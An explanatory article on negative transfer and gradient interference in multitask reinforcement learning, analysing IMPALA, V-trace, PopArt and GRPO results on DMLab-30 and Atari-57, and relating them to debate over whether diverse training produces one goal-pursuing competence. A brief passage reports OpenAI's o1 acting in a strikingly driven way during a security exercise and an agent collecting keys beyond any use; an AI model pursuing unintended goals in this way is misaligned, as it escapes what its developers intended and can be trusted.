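# Negative transfer and gradient interference in multitask reinforcement learning

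## What multitask reinforcement learning is, and why interference bears on AI risk

Multitask reinforcement learning trains one agent, usually a neural network, on several tasks in the same training run, with rewards for success at each task. The tasks may be video games, robot arm movements or, in recent language models, mathematics and programming problems. Practising one task sometimes makes the agent better at another, which researchers call positive transfer. They call it negative transfer when the agent ends up worse at a task because it also trained on others. Interference is the process behind negative transfer, in which an update that improves performance on one task reduces performance on another.

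Most people who study interference want to get rid of it. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026), for example, lists it among the common obstacles for multitask agents. But interference also matters to a dispute about the risks of advanced AI. Some writers expect training on many different tasks to produce a system with one general ability to pursue goals, which it could then use to pursue goals that nobody intended. Others doubt that such training would naturally produce a single system, and cite interference between tasks as a reason.

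### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a maze or a game, over a series of steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new state and a number called the reward. In a maze, the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses. For every state, the policy gives each available action a probability, and training consists of changing those probabilities so that the agent collects more reward. Since an action may pay off only much later, the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present moment on, with distant rewards counting for less:

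$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step from now adds 8.1 to the return.

The value function gives the value of each state, which is the average return the agent would get from that state onward if it kept to its current policy. In the maze, a junction next to the exit has a much higher value than a dead end.

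Many algorithms learn a policy and a value function together. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, used one of this kind, an actor-critic algorithm. The "actor" is the policy $\pi$ and the "critic" is a running estimate $v$ of the value function. After the agent has taken action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, the algorithm changes the policy in proportion to

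$$(G_t - v(S_t)) \, \nabla \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t).$$

The second factor is the direction of change to the network that would most quickly make the chosen action more probable. The first factor sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. Suppose the critic's estimate at some junction is 3, the agent turns left, and the return is 5. The difference is +2, so the update makes a left turn more likely at that junction. If the return had been 1, the difference would have been −2 and the update would have made a left turn less likely. A return of 3 would leave the policy unchanged.

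The critic learns at the same time, by moving its estimate towards the returns the agent obtains. As the agent improves, the estimate rises, and a return that once strengthened an action no longer does. Complete returns can take a long time to arrive, so Hessel and colleagues sum the rewards over a limited number of steps and use the critic's estimate for the rest.

### What it means for tasks to share weights

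A neural network turns its input (the picture on a screen, say) into its output (probabilities of actions) through layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, which hold everything the network has learned. A loss function measures how badly the network is doing, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Training consists of a very large number of gradient steps, each of which moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

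In multitask reinforcement learning, an agent learns several tasks in parallel, each with its own reward and often its own rules. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) formally states the aim as maximising the expected return averaged over all the tasks. Hessel and colleagues distinguish this from learning tasks one after another, and from training a single network to imitate several experts that have already trained separately. An agent that trains on a single task or domain is called a specialist, and multitask agents are usually compared with specialists.

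Hessel and colleagues trained an agent that uses the same policy weights for every task. Many copies of the agent play at once, each in its own environment, and send 100-step stretches of play to a central learner, which updates a single network. The copies fetch the latest weights before each new stretch. In the network, a stack of layers processes the image and a recurrent layer carries information from one moment to the next. The network computes action probabilities from the recurrent layer's output. Only the critic has a separate output for each task, and the agent does not need the critic after training. Other designs share less; for example, one of the agents that McLean and colleagues tested has a separate output layer for choosing actions in each task.

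When tasks share weights, a training step for one task changes behaviour on the others, and whether it helps or harms another task depends on what that task requires of the same weights. In a toy network with one weight, $w$, starting at 0, suppose task A has the loss $(w-2)^2$, which is lowest at 2, and task B has the loss $(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1. The gradient of A's loss at 0 is −4, so a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 0.4. A's loss falls from 4 to 2.56, but B's loss rises from 1 to 1.96, even though the step used no data from B. If the best setting for B had been 3 instead, the same step would have cut B's loss from 9 to 6.76.

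Real networks have far more weights, so they have more ways to avoid conflicts between tasks. Suppose small bright objects fall from the top of the screen in two games, and the player has to catch them in the first and dodge them in the second. Layers that detect small moving objects help in both games, so sharing them is useful. But an update from the first game may also strengthen the link between "object overhead" and "move underneath it", which is the wrong response in the second. The network can avoid this problem if other weights distinguish the two games, so that the same object can lead to different actions.

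How easily an agent can tell which task it faces depends partly on its inputs. McLean and colleagues give their agents a code that identifies the current task. Hessel and colleagues give their agent no such label, so it has to infer the task from the images and the first rewards of an episode. They note that this is harder than the standard set-up.

### The three main test suites

Atari-57 is a collection of 57 Atari 2600 games. Their rules of motion are inconsistent with one another, and their scoring systems differ enormously. Researchers therefore convert each score into a human-normalised score, where random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%, and usually report the median over the games. Hessel and colleagues point out that the median in most earlier Atari research came from a set of agents that had each trained on one game, whereas theirs describes a single agent playing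 all 57.

DMLab-30 consists of 30 levels in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator. All the levels share a first-person view and the same dynamics, so an agent that has learned to steer down a corridor in one level can presumably use that skill in another. Such transfer is much less obvious between two unrelated Atari games. The levels still look different, since some are natural landscapes and others mazes, and they require different abilities, including navigation, memory, planning, laser tag and connecting words to objects. Researchers usually report a mean human-normalised score, capping each level's contribution so that a few very high scores don't raise the average too much.

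Of the three, Meta-World has the most similar tasks. It contains 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, a Sawyer, such as closing a door, opening a drawer, or picking up an object and placing it somewhere else. MT10 is a set of 10 of these tasks, and MT50 is all 50. The positions of objects and goals vary between attempts, and the score is the mean success rate over tasks. In MT10 and MT50 the agent faces only tasks it has trained on, so a high score is evidence of breadth but very little evidence of how the agent would handle a new task.

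### One competence or many skills

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential paper on how trained systems might develop their own aims, gives a well-known version of the argument that diverse training leads to a general pursuer of goals. It argues that training can either tune a collection of rules of thumb or produce a "mesa-optimiser", a learned algorithm that itself searches for good actions. In this account, search becomes more advantageous as situations become more varied, because it can find the right action for each case, while a rule of thumb has to work in every case. The paper offers this as a theoretical consideration and does not claim that existing systems worked this way.

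Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply this idea to large language models that developers fine-tune on a wide range of computer tasks. They expect such models to increasingly choose their behaviour by predicting its outcomes, and to favour some outcomes over others across many tasks and long periods.

A popular form of the argument appears in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk. The page describes a computer-security exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 behaved in a strikingly driven way, and stresses that o1 had been trained to solve generic puzzles, not to hack. *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the same supplement, uses "wants" to mean that an AI reliably steers events towards certain outcomes and adapts when obstacles appear,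 so the claim does not depend on machines having feelings.

The best-known reply is Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler expects broad AI capability to come from many focused components working together, as a company combines chemists with accountants. Drexler cites Teh et al. (2017) as evidence that transfer is difficult even among similar games, and therefore doubts that training one undifferentiated system on a comprehensive range of radically different tasks would offer a compelling advantage. This argument is mainly about what will be efficient to build. It leaves open what happens inside a single network if developers train one on everything anyway.

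A *single competence* is one learned mechanism for choosing actions towards goals, which the agent uses across tasks. A *federation of skills* is several such mechanisms in one network or system, each of which the agent uses for some of the tasks. A network might use the same layers to recognise objects in every game but choose its actions by a different routine in each, and it would then be a federation of skills despite the shared vision. Some cases are intermediate, such as a network with one mechanism for all the navigation tasks and another for everything else.

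Unified skills don't imply unified goals, or vice versa, because a policy could use one planning mechanism to pursue many unrelated goals or a patchwork of skills to pursue a single goal. Ngo and colleagues allow that a policy may learn several goals at once. They also describe an agent that was trained to open boxes with keys. In a test where it already had more keys than it could use, it went on competently collecting them.

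A network that plays 57 games well could be using one mechanism for all of them or different mechanisms for different games, and we can't tell which from its scores alone. Interference between tasks may provide some indirect evidence. Progress on one task should tend to help the others if they all use the same mechanism, and to hurt them if they need different mechanisms that have to fit into the same weights. But tasks can also hurt one another for reasons that have little to do with how the network chooses its actions, so this inference depends on correctly identifying the cause of the harm.

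Researchers have proposed three main causes of negative transfer: unequal reward scales, conflicting gradients and limited capacity. Papers do not always distinguish them. *DaCe-DT* (2026), for instance, describes conflicting gradients as a persistent challenge for multitask agents and treats "negative transfer" and "gradient interference" as other names for the same thing. This shorthand is harmless when the goal is to improve a benchmark score, but the distinction matters here because interference that disappears after rescaling the rewards is poor evidence that the tasks needed separate mechanisms.

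## Measuring transfer: IMPALA on DMLab-30 and Atari

Transfer is the difference between two scores on the same task, one from the multitask agent and one from a baseline agent:

$$T_i = J_i^{\text{multi}} - J_i^{\text{base}}$$

Here $J_i$ is an agent's score on task $i$. Transfer is positive if $T_i$ is above zero and negative if it is below. The usual baseline is a specialist, an agent trained only on task $i$. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which covers supervised learning, a source task transfers positively to a target task if training on both gives a better result on the target than training on the target alone. But "training on the target alone" can mean several things, and the sign of $T_i$ can depend on which one a researcher picks.

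Suppose a specialist in a maze game scores 50 after 100 million frames and 70 after 200 million. A multitask agent that plays 100 million frames each of the maze game and a second game scores 60 on the maze. Transfer is +10 relative to the specialist with equal data on the maze game, so playing the second game helped. It is −10 relative to the specialist with equal total data, because another 100 million frames of the maze would have helped more. Someone who needs an agent for both games will usually care about the first comparison, since two specialists would also have to divide the 200 million frames between them.

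The size of the budget matters too. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers a single task that falls into phases, where a designer can train either one shared policy or a specialist for each phase. Assume that the specialists would win with unlimited data. Each of them still needs some minimum amount of practice, $B_{0,m}$ for phase $m$, to keep its advantage. If the phases get equal shares of the data, then a total budget of

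$$B \ge M \max_m B_{0,m}$$

is enough for all $M$ specialists to stay ahead. With ten phases and a slowest specialist that needs 5 million steps, 50 million steps will do. The specialists might win with less, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary. Still, an experiment that stops early can favour sharing even where a longer one would favour specialists.

Researchers usually tune a learning algorithm by trying many combinations of settings, such as the size of a gradient step, and keeping the best. A specialist can have its own settings for its task, while a multitask agent normally has to use one combination for every task. A fair baseline should probably let specialists have their own settings if the comparison is meant to show what a developer gains or loses by training one agent. Tuning both sides in the same way is cleaner for testing whether experience of one task helps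 with another.

### How IMPALA works

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) presented the first large comparison of this kind on both DMLab-30 and Atari-57. Its agent, the Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture, was designed mainly for speed. Earlier methods could need a billion frames and several days for a single domain, so training on dozens was impractical.

Hessel and colleagues took their set-up from IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent, called actors, play the tasks and one learner makes all the gradient steps. To train on 30 levels at once, Espeholt and colleagues gave each level a fixed number of actors. Their network gets no task label either.

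The actors don't wait for the learner, so their data is slightly stale. By the time a stretch of play reaches the learner, the learner's policy $\pi$ has moved on from the older policy $\mu$ that the actor was using. Rewards collected under $\mu$ are then a biased guide to how well $\pi$ would do. V-trace, the method that Espeholt and colleagues devised to correct this, compares how probable each action is under the two policies:

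$$\rho_t = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}\right), \qquad c_t = \min\left(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action. The critic's new target for the state at time $s$ is its old estimate $V(x_s)$ plus a weighted sum of surprises over the next $n$ steps:

$$v_s = V(x_s) + \rho_s \delta_s + \gamma \, c_s \, \rho_{s+1} \delta_{s+1} + \gamma^2 \, c_s c_{s+1} \, \rho_{s+2} \delta_{s+2} + \dots$$

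The temporal-difference error at step $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the critic's estimate for the current state. Suppose an actor turned left when its policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, and the learner's current policy gives it only 0.1. The ratio of the learner's probability to the actor's is 0.2, so the error is multiplied by 0.2. If the current policy gave a left turn a probability of 0.9, the ratio would be 1.8, and the limit $\bar\rho$, which Espeholt and colleagues set to 1, would reduce it to 1. The factors $c_s, c_{s+1}, \ldots$ reduce the influence of later errors when the current policy would rarely take the earlier actions. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the target is the ordinary $n$-step return.

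The V-trace correction makes a large difference on some levels. On a laser tag level with three opponents, single-task agents averaged 31.3 points with V-trace and 5.0 with no correction. Without such a correction, it would be hard to tell whether a low multitask score came from interference or from stale data.

### The averages on DMLab-30

On DMLab-30, Espeholt and colleagues compared 30 specialists, each trained on a single level, with several multitask agents. They tested every agent on 500 episodes per level and reported the mean human-normalised score, with each level's score capped at 100%.

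| Agent | How the settings were chosen | Mean capped score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 specialists | 24 combinations, one shared by all levels | 44.5% |
| One multitask agent | 24 combinations | 46.5% |
| One multitask agent | population-based training | 49.4% |

All the agents use the same deep network design, with about 1.6 million weights. Each specialist has its own copy, so the 30 together have about 48 million. Espeholt and colleagues plot progress against total frames across all levels, so they compare the multitask agent with 30 specialists that together have used the same amount of data. The multitask agent therefore had no unfair advantage in data or network size.

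It did have one in tuning. Population-based training runs 24 copies of the agent in parallel and occasionally compares a copy with another chosen at random. If the other's mean score is more than 5 percentage points higher, the first copy takes on its weights and settings. Whether or not this happens, the method then randomly raises or lowers some of the first copy's settings by a factor of 1.2. Settings can therefore change during training, and the weights and settings of successful copies spread to others.

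Espeholt and colleagues emphasise the 4.9-point gap between the specialists and the multitask agent with population-based training, and they attribute it to positive transfer. But 2.9 of those points appeared when population-based training improved the multitask agent's tuning, and the specialists were never tuned that way. The closer comparison is between the specialists' 44.5% and the multitask agent's 46.5% without population-based training, a gain of 2.0 points.

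Even this smaller gain depends on the choice of baseline, because the specialists all had to use the same settings, although 30 separate networks could each have their own learning rate. Another experiment in the same paper gives a hint of how much this may have lowered their scores. Espeholt and colleagues trained single-task agents on a few levels and, for each level, averaged the best three of 24 combinations of settings. Four of those levels also belong to DMLab-30. The table gives raw scores, and the last column shows the multitask agent with population-based training.

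| Level | Specialist, shared settings | Single-task agents, settings chosen for the level | Multitask agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rooms_watermaze` | 26.9 | 46.8 | 31.1 |
| `rooms_keys_doors_puzzle` | 28.0 | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| `lasertag_three_opponents_small` | 19.1 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| `explore_goal_locations_small` | 209.4 | 229.2 | 252.5 |

On `rooms_watermaze`, the multitask agent shows positive transfer against the first single-task baseline and clearly negative transfer against the second. The baselines differ in more than their settings, since the researchers clipped rewards differently and may have trained for different lengths of time. The table therefore suggests that a gain of 2.0 points could depend on the choice of baseline, but it doesn't prove that properly tuned single-task agents would have come out ahead overall.

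### Level by level

An appendix to the paper lists raw scores on every level for the specialists and for the multitask agent with population-based training. The multitask agent scores higher than the specialists on 19 levels, lower on 8 and the same on 3.

To compare levels, one has to normalise the raw scores. On `natlab_fixed_large_map`, which has natural-looking terrain, random play earns 2.2 and the human reference player 36.9. The specialist scored 34.7 and the multitask agent 12.2:

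$$\frac{34.7 - 2.2}{36.9 - 2.2} \approx 94\%, \qquad \frac{12.2 - 2.2}{36.9 - 2.2} \approx 29\%$$

Training on the other 29 levels thus went along with a fall from nearly human play to less than a third of the way there. On `language_select_located_object`, where the agent has to find an object from a description of its position, random play earns 1.9 and the human player 280.7. The specialist scored 189.0 and the multitask agent 301.7:

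$$\frac{189.0 - 1.9}{280.7 - 1.9} \approx 67\%, \qquad \frac{301.7 - 1.9}{280.7 - 1.9} \approx 108\%$$

The cap reduces the second figure to 100%, so this level contributes a gain of 33 points. On another language level, `language_answer_quantitative_question`, both agents score above the human, so capping removes the multitask agent's lead.

The same calculation across all 30 levels gives total gains of about 329 points and total losses of about 181. The net gain of about 147 points, divided by 30, is the 4.9-point improvement in the average. Several levels had very large gains or losses, but the average would have been the same if the agent had gained 4.9 points on every level.

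The changes also cluster by type of level. All eight levels whose names begin with "explore" improved, by 4 to 27 points, and together they account for more than four points of the average. All three natural-terrain levels got worse, by 65, 22 and 20 points. The level that lost 65 points keeps the same large map every time, as its name suggests, so a specialist can presumably memorise it. That knowledge would be useless on any other level, so a shared network would be less likely to retain it. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the smaller losses on the other two levels, where the map varies.

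The laser tag results are harder to explain. On three of the four levels, the specialists learned almost nothing and the multitask agent did at least somewhat better, reaching 23% on one of them. On the fourth, the specialist reached 61% and the multitask agent only 36%. The pattern recurs elsewhere in the suite. The multitask agent was worse on four of the six levels where specialists scored above 80%, and better on six of the nine where they scored below 20%. This is partly because scores are capped, which leaves little room to improve on a high one. But an agent that has learned to move around and approach objects on some levels may also be more likely to find the first rewards on another by chance, and sharing may hurt performance once a specialist could have got started by itself.

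Two of the three ties provide no evidence about transfer because they are on psychology-style tests where neither agent scored any points. Hessel and colleagues later found that some levels were impossible with the actions available to these agents.

### What the missing error bars allow one to conclude

Two reinforcement learning runs with the same settings can end with different scores because the network started from different random weights or the agent happened to find a reward early. In a 2024 paper on a training platform called Cleanba, Huang, Weng and colleagues showed that actor-learner systems can be hard to reproduce even when the settings are controlled. Espeholt and colleagues report the best score for each kind of agent but no measure of the spread between repeated runs, so the effect of chance has to be estimated from other sources.

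Later work on DMLab-30 gives a rough idea of how much scores vary. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a multitask agent's human-normalised scores on single levels with margins of about 1 to 3 points, for example 77.0 ± 3.4 on `explore_goal_locations_large`. If the 2018 agents varied by similar amounts, chance could explain the multitask agent's gains of about 4 points on the two `explore_object_rewards` levels, but not a loss of 65 points.

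The 2.0-point gain in the average is harder to judge because the errors on the 30 levels aren't independent. If they were, and each level's difference had an error of 4 points, the error of the average would be only $4/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.7, and a gain of 2.0 would look fairly convincing. But the multitask score comes from a single network, so a lucky run may raise the scores on many levels together, and choosing the best of 24 runs then favors luck. This affects the specialists less because their average combines 30 separate runs, in which good and bad luck partly cancel out.

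Later replications are somewhat reassuring. Hessel and colleagues ran each of their multitask agents three times on DMLab-30, and the results for different agents did not overlap. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) also reports three repetitions of most of its DMLab-30 sweeps. It notes that choosing the best agent after averaging over many episodes and levels gives a much steadier result than choosing before averaging. However, these replications compare multitask agents with one another, and testing transfer would also require repeated runs of the specialists. Reporting has since improved. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages over five runs and gives 95% confidence intervals.

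Multitask training seems to have substantially changed performance on particular DMLab levels, improving some and worsening others. It is still an open question whether it helped on average compared with equally tuned specialists.

### Atari-57

The Atari results are much clearer. Espeholt and colleagues trained one agent on all 57 games and compared it with specialists trained on one game each, using 200 million frames per game in both cases. The multitask agent's median human-normalised score was 59.7%, against 191.8% for the specialists. Its mean was 176.9%, against 957.6%. The means are so high because scores are not capped, and a few games allow scores many times the human player's.

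The result doesn't depend on the choice of average. The multitask agent had a lower raw score than the specialist on 48 games, a higher one on 8, and tied on Montezuma's Revenge, where both scored zero. Many of the losses were large. In Space Invaders the specialist scored 43,596 and the multitask agent 200, and in Breakout they scored 787 and 36.

Tuning can't explain this, because it favoured the multitask agent here too. That agent had population-based training, while the specialists used one fixed set of hyperparameters, which the researchers had tuned for an older algorithm, A3C, on six games. The specialists did have a small advantage, because each chose only among the actions its game uses, while the multitask agent had to choose among all 18 in every game.

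Two of the multitask agent's eight wins, Enduro and Freeway, resemble the laser tag results. The specialists scored zero in both games, while the multitask agent scored 971 in Enduro and 21 in Freeway. The multitask agent may have transferred something useful from other games, or the specialists' fixed settings may have been wrong for these two.

Espeholt and colleagues describe the multitask agent as competitive with specialists that use A3C and a smaller network, a common baseline at the time. That comparison shows progress, but it doesn't measure transfer, because the agents differ in algorithm and network as well as in the number of games. A single agent can score above 59.7% on Atari. In *V-MPO* (2019), one agent trained with a different algorithm passed the human median on the same 57 games after about 4 billion frames, roughly 70 million per game.

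Choosing a baseline is still a problem in more recent experiments. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play 26 Atari games by planning ahead with a learned model of the game. Separate agents for each game had a mean human-normalised score of 0.38 and a median of 0.21, where 1 is human level. A single network of the same basic design, trained on all 26 games, had a mean of 0.31 and a median of 0.16. Another version used a mixture of experts, in which a learned router sends each input through a few of several parallel sub-networks, and had a mean of 0.39 and a median of 0.16.

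The new agent's mean is slightly higher than the specialists', but its median is much lower. Pu and colleagues take the mean as confirmation of the agent's overall advantage. On a second suite of 18 simulated movement tasks, the agent's mean is lower than the specialists' (769.7 against 787.2) and its median is higher (887.3 against 875.1), and there they call the median particularly informative. Yet the agent is behind on 11 of those tasks, ahead on 5 and tied on 2. A median can rise while most tasks get worse because it depends only on the tasks in the middle of the ranking. The Atari comparison is further complicated because the specialists used the older design. The comparison between 0.38 and 0.31 is the only one that changes just the number of games, and it shows negative transfer.

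### Does similarity between tasks explain the difference?

Transfer was better on DMLab-30 than on Atari, presumably because the DMLab-30 levels share a viewpoint and physics and so are more alike than the Atari games. The results within DMLab-30 are consistent with this explanation, since the eight exploration levels, which are closely related, all improved, while the natural landscapes, which look least like the other levels, all got worse.

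If so, this would bear on whether diverse training yields one competence or many. We would expect improvement across all the exploration levels if the agent used a single mechanism for finding its way to a goal, but also if it shared only its visual processing across levels and had a separate way of choosing actions in each. Similarity between tasks makes both kinds of sharing easier.

The evidence that task similarity explains transfer is also weaker than it looks. These experiments didn't vary similarity while holding everything else constant. DMLab-30 and Atari-57 also differ in the number of tasks, and the Atari network has no recurrent layer, so it sees only the last four frames. The laser tag levels are about as similar as tasks can be, yet their results split three to one. Most importantly, Atari games give out points on very different scales and at different rates, so some games influence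 the shared weights much more than others. Hessel and colleagues later raised a single agent's median score on Atari-57 above human level by correcting only for this imbalance, without changing the games.

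## Tasks that dominate training: reward scale and PopArt

Task dominance occurs when one task has the most influence on the shared updates, either because its gradients are larger or because it produces useful gradients more often. It caused much of the multitask agent's poor result on Atari-57.

### Why large returns produce large updates

The size of an actor-critic update depends on the gap between the return and the critic's estimate, $G_t - v(S_t)$. Suppose a good move in one game brings a return of 12 when the critic estimated 10, and an equally good move in another brings 1,200 when it estimated 1,000. The gaps are 2 and 200, so, other things being equal, the second move changes the policy a hundred times as much. The critic's updates depend on the same gap, so they grow too.

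Hessel and colleagues say the size of the updates from each task depends on the scale of its rewards, how sparse they are, and how competent the agent already is. As the agent improves at a task, its returns rise, which gives that task still more influence. When they trained one agent on all 57 games, its running average of returns passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never went above 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q\*bert, the statistics also changed by several orders of magnitude during training, so no fixed set of task weights could have kept the games in balance.

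Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the lower layers of a network are even more sensitive to scale. If all the values a network must predict double, its errors and the weights its last layer needs both double. The gradient in the lower layers scales with the product of the two, so it quadruples. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured typical gradient sizes for agents that each trained on a single Atari game. Across 95% of the games, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude. A step size that suits one game would be far too large or too small for another.

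### Reward clipping

The usual remedy at the time was reward clipping, which sets every reward above 1 to 1 and every reward below −1 to −1. DeepMind's DQN, which learned many Atari games with the same settings, clipped rewards this way, as did the multitask IMPALA agent that scored 59.7%.

Clipping rewards makes training easier by changing the agent's objective. In a game with no negative rewards, the agent maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, far more than a pellet, but after clipping both are worth 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets. When they removed clipping and normalised the returns instead, the agent learned to hunt ghosts.

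Training on unclipped rewards doesn't always lead to better play, though. In Time Pilot, the agent with unclipped rewards rushed to shoot a mothership for a large bonus, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. *Return-based Scaling*, a 2021 paper on a related method, observes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

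Clipping is also a problem for multitask agents because it doesn't correct for differences in how often games give rewards. With a discount of 0.99, a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 100, while a game that gives a reward of 1 every 500 steps has an average return of 0.2. These returns differ by a factor of 500 even though both games' rewards are clipped. In van Hasselt and colleagues' measurements, clipping reduced the spread of gradient sizes from more than six orders of magnitude to almost four.

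### How PopArt works

PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") normalises returns instead of rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced it for single tasks, and Hessel and colleagues extended it to many tasks by keeping separate statistics for each.

For every task $i$, the algorithm maintains a running mean $\mu_i$ of the returns and a running mean $\nu_i$ of their squares. After a new return $G$, it updates them:

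$$\mu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu_i + \beta G, \qquad \nu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu_i + \beta G^2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\nu_i - \mu_i^2}$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is the task's scale. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly old returns lose weight in the statistics; Hessel and colleagues set it to 0.0003.

The critic has one output per task, which predicts a normalised value $n_i$. Multiplying by the scale and adding the mean recovers the value in the game's own points:

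$$v_i(s) = \sigma_i \, n_i(s) + \mu_i, \qquad n_i(s) = w_i \cdot f(s) + b_i$$

Here $f(s)$ stands for the features that the shared layers compute from the state, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights of the last layer for task $i$. Both the actor and the critic then learn from the normalised gap

$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s) = \frac{G - v_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

This is the ordinary actor-critic gap divided by the task's scale. If the two games in the earlier example have scales of 10 and 1,000, gaps of 2 and 200 both become 0.2.

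There is a complication, because changing $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ would also change every prediction the critic makes for that task, including the ones that were already right. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment. If $r = \sigma_i / \sigma_i'$ is the ratio of the old scale to the new one, the adjusted weights are

$$w_i' = r\,w_i, \qquad b_i' = r\,b_i - \frac{\mu_i' - \mu_i}{\sigma_i'}.$$

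Suppose there is one feature with the value 3, and that $w = 2$, $b = 1$, the mean is 0 and the scale is 10. The normalised prediction is $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$ and the value is 70. Higher returns now move the mean to 50 and the scale to 20. (A real update would be much smaller.) With the old weights, the critic would suddenly predict $20 \times 7 + 50 = 190$. The ratio $r$ is 0.5, so the correction gives

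$$w' = 0.5 \times 2 = 1, \qquad b' = 0.5 \times 1 - \frac{50 - 0}{20} = -2.$$

The normalised prediction is now $1 \times 3 - 2 = 1$, and the value is $20 \times 1 + 50 = 70$, as before.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether this correction matters by training a small network to convert binary numbers to decimal. The numbers went up to 1,023, except that 65,535 appeared once every 1,000 examples. Without normalisation, the network needed a very small step size to remain stable when the large number appeared, so it learned little between appearances. Normalisation alone allowed larger steps, but each appearance of the large number disrupted the predictions for all the small ones. Combining normalisation with the correction avoided both problems.

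In the multitask agent, each stretch of play updates the shared policy and only the critic output for its own task.

### What PopArt changed on Atari and DMLab

Hessel and colleagues compared IMPALA with and without PopArt, using population-based training for both. The Atari figures are medians of human-normalised scores and the DMLab figures are capped means. "Human starts" are tests that begin from positions reached in human play.

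| Test | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-57, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari-57, clipped rewards, human starts | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Atari-57, unclipped rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Atari-57, unclipped rewards, human starts | 1.0% | 93.7% |
| DMLab-30, training levels | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DMLab-30, test levels | 58.4% | 72.8% |

With unclipped rewards, the ordinary agent learned nothing on at least half of the games, while the PopArt agent did almost as well as it had with clipping. The gain on DMLab-30 is smaller, perhaps because the agents there already trained on compressed rewards, which capped each positive reward at 5. Results on the test levels are weaker evidence of generalisation than the name suggests, since only two of the 30 levels have a separate version that the agent did not train on.

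PopArt gives the critic a separate output for each task, so the improvement could have come from the extra weights. Hessel and colleagues checked this with a third agent that had the separate outputs but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, both with and without reward clipping, so the improvement must have come from the normalisation.

This result bears on whether different games require different mechanisms. The improved agent used one policy network for all 57 games, with no task label. Such a network could therefore play more of the games well, and the earlier median of 59.7% must have had another cause.

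But PopArt did not remove all the negative transfer. On the same amount of data, the IMPALA specialists reached a median of 191.8%, so PopArt closed about two-fifths of the gap between them and the multitask agent (51 of 132 points). The rest could be due to conflicting gradients, limited capacity, or some form of dominance that PopArt does not correct.

McLean and colleagues report that the second version of Meta-World's reward functions was designed to keep differences in scale between tasks small, because early multitask research had found these differences to be a major difficulty. Reward scale is therefore a less likely cause of negative transfer on that version than on Atari.

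### The missing actions in DMLab-30

The original agent performed poorly on DMLab-30 partly because Espeholt and colleagues had given it only nine actions, a limitation unrelated to learning several tasks. It could turn left or right at only one speed and could not look up or down, which made some of the psychology-style levels impossible. Hessel and colleagues expanded the set to 15 actions, which let the agent look up and down and turn at slow or fast speeds. Slow turns are useful for aiming in laser tag.

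With the new actions, plain IMPALA scored 60.6% on the training levels, compared with 49.4% in the original paper. The two experiments used populations of different sizes, so the 11-point difference is only a rough estimate of what the new actions contributed. Still, it is nearly as large as the 13 points that PopArt added afterwards.

The earlier comparison between the multitask agent and the specialists is still valid because all of those agents had the same nine actions. However, the performance gap between the multitask agent and a human player is a poor measure of interference on levels that require movements the agent cannot make.

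### Normalisation in language-model training

Developers of language models have recently run into the same problem. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model answers a prompt several times, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

This division puts all prompts on the same scale, but it can greatly exaggerate small differences. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73. If one earns 0.62 and the others 0.60, its advantage is also 1.73. Leaving out the division avoids this, but then tasks with widely varying rewards dominate again.

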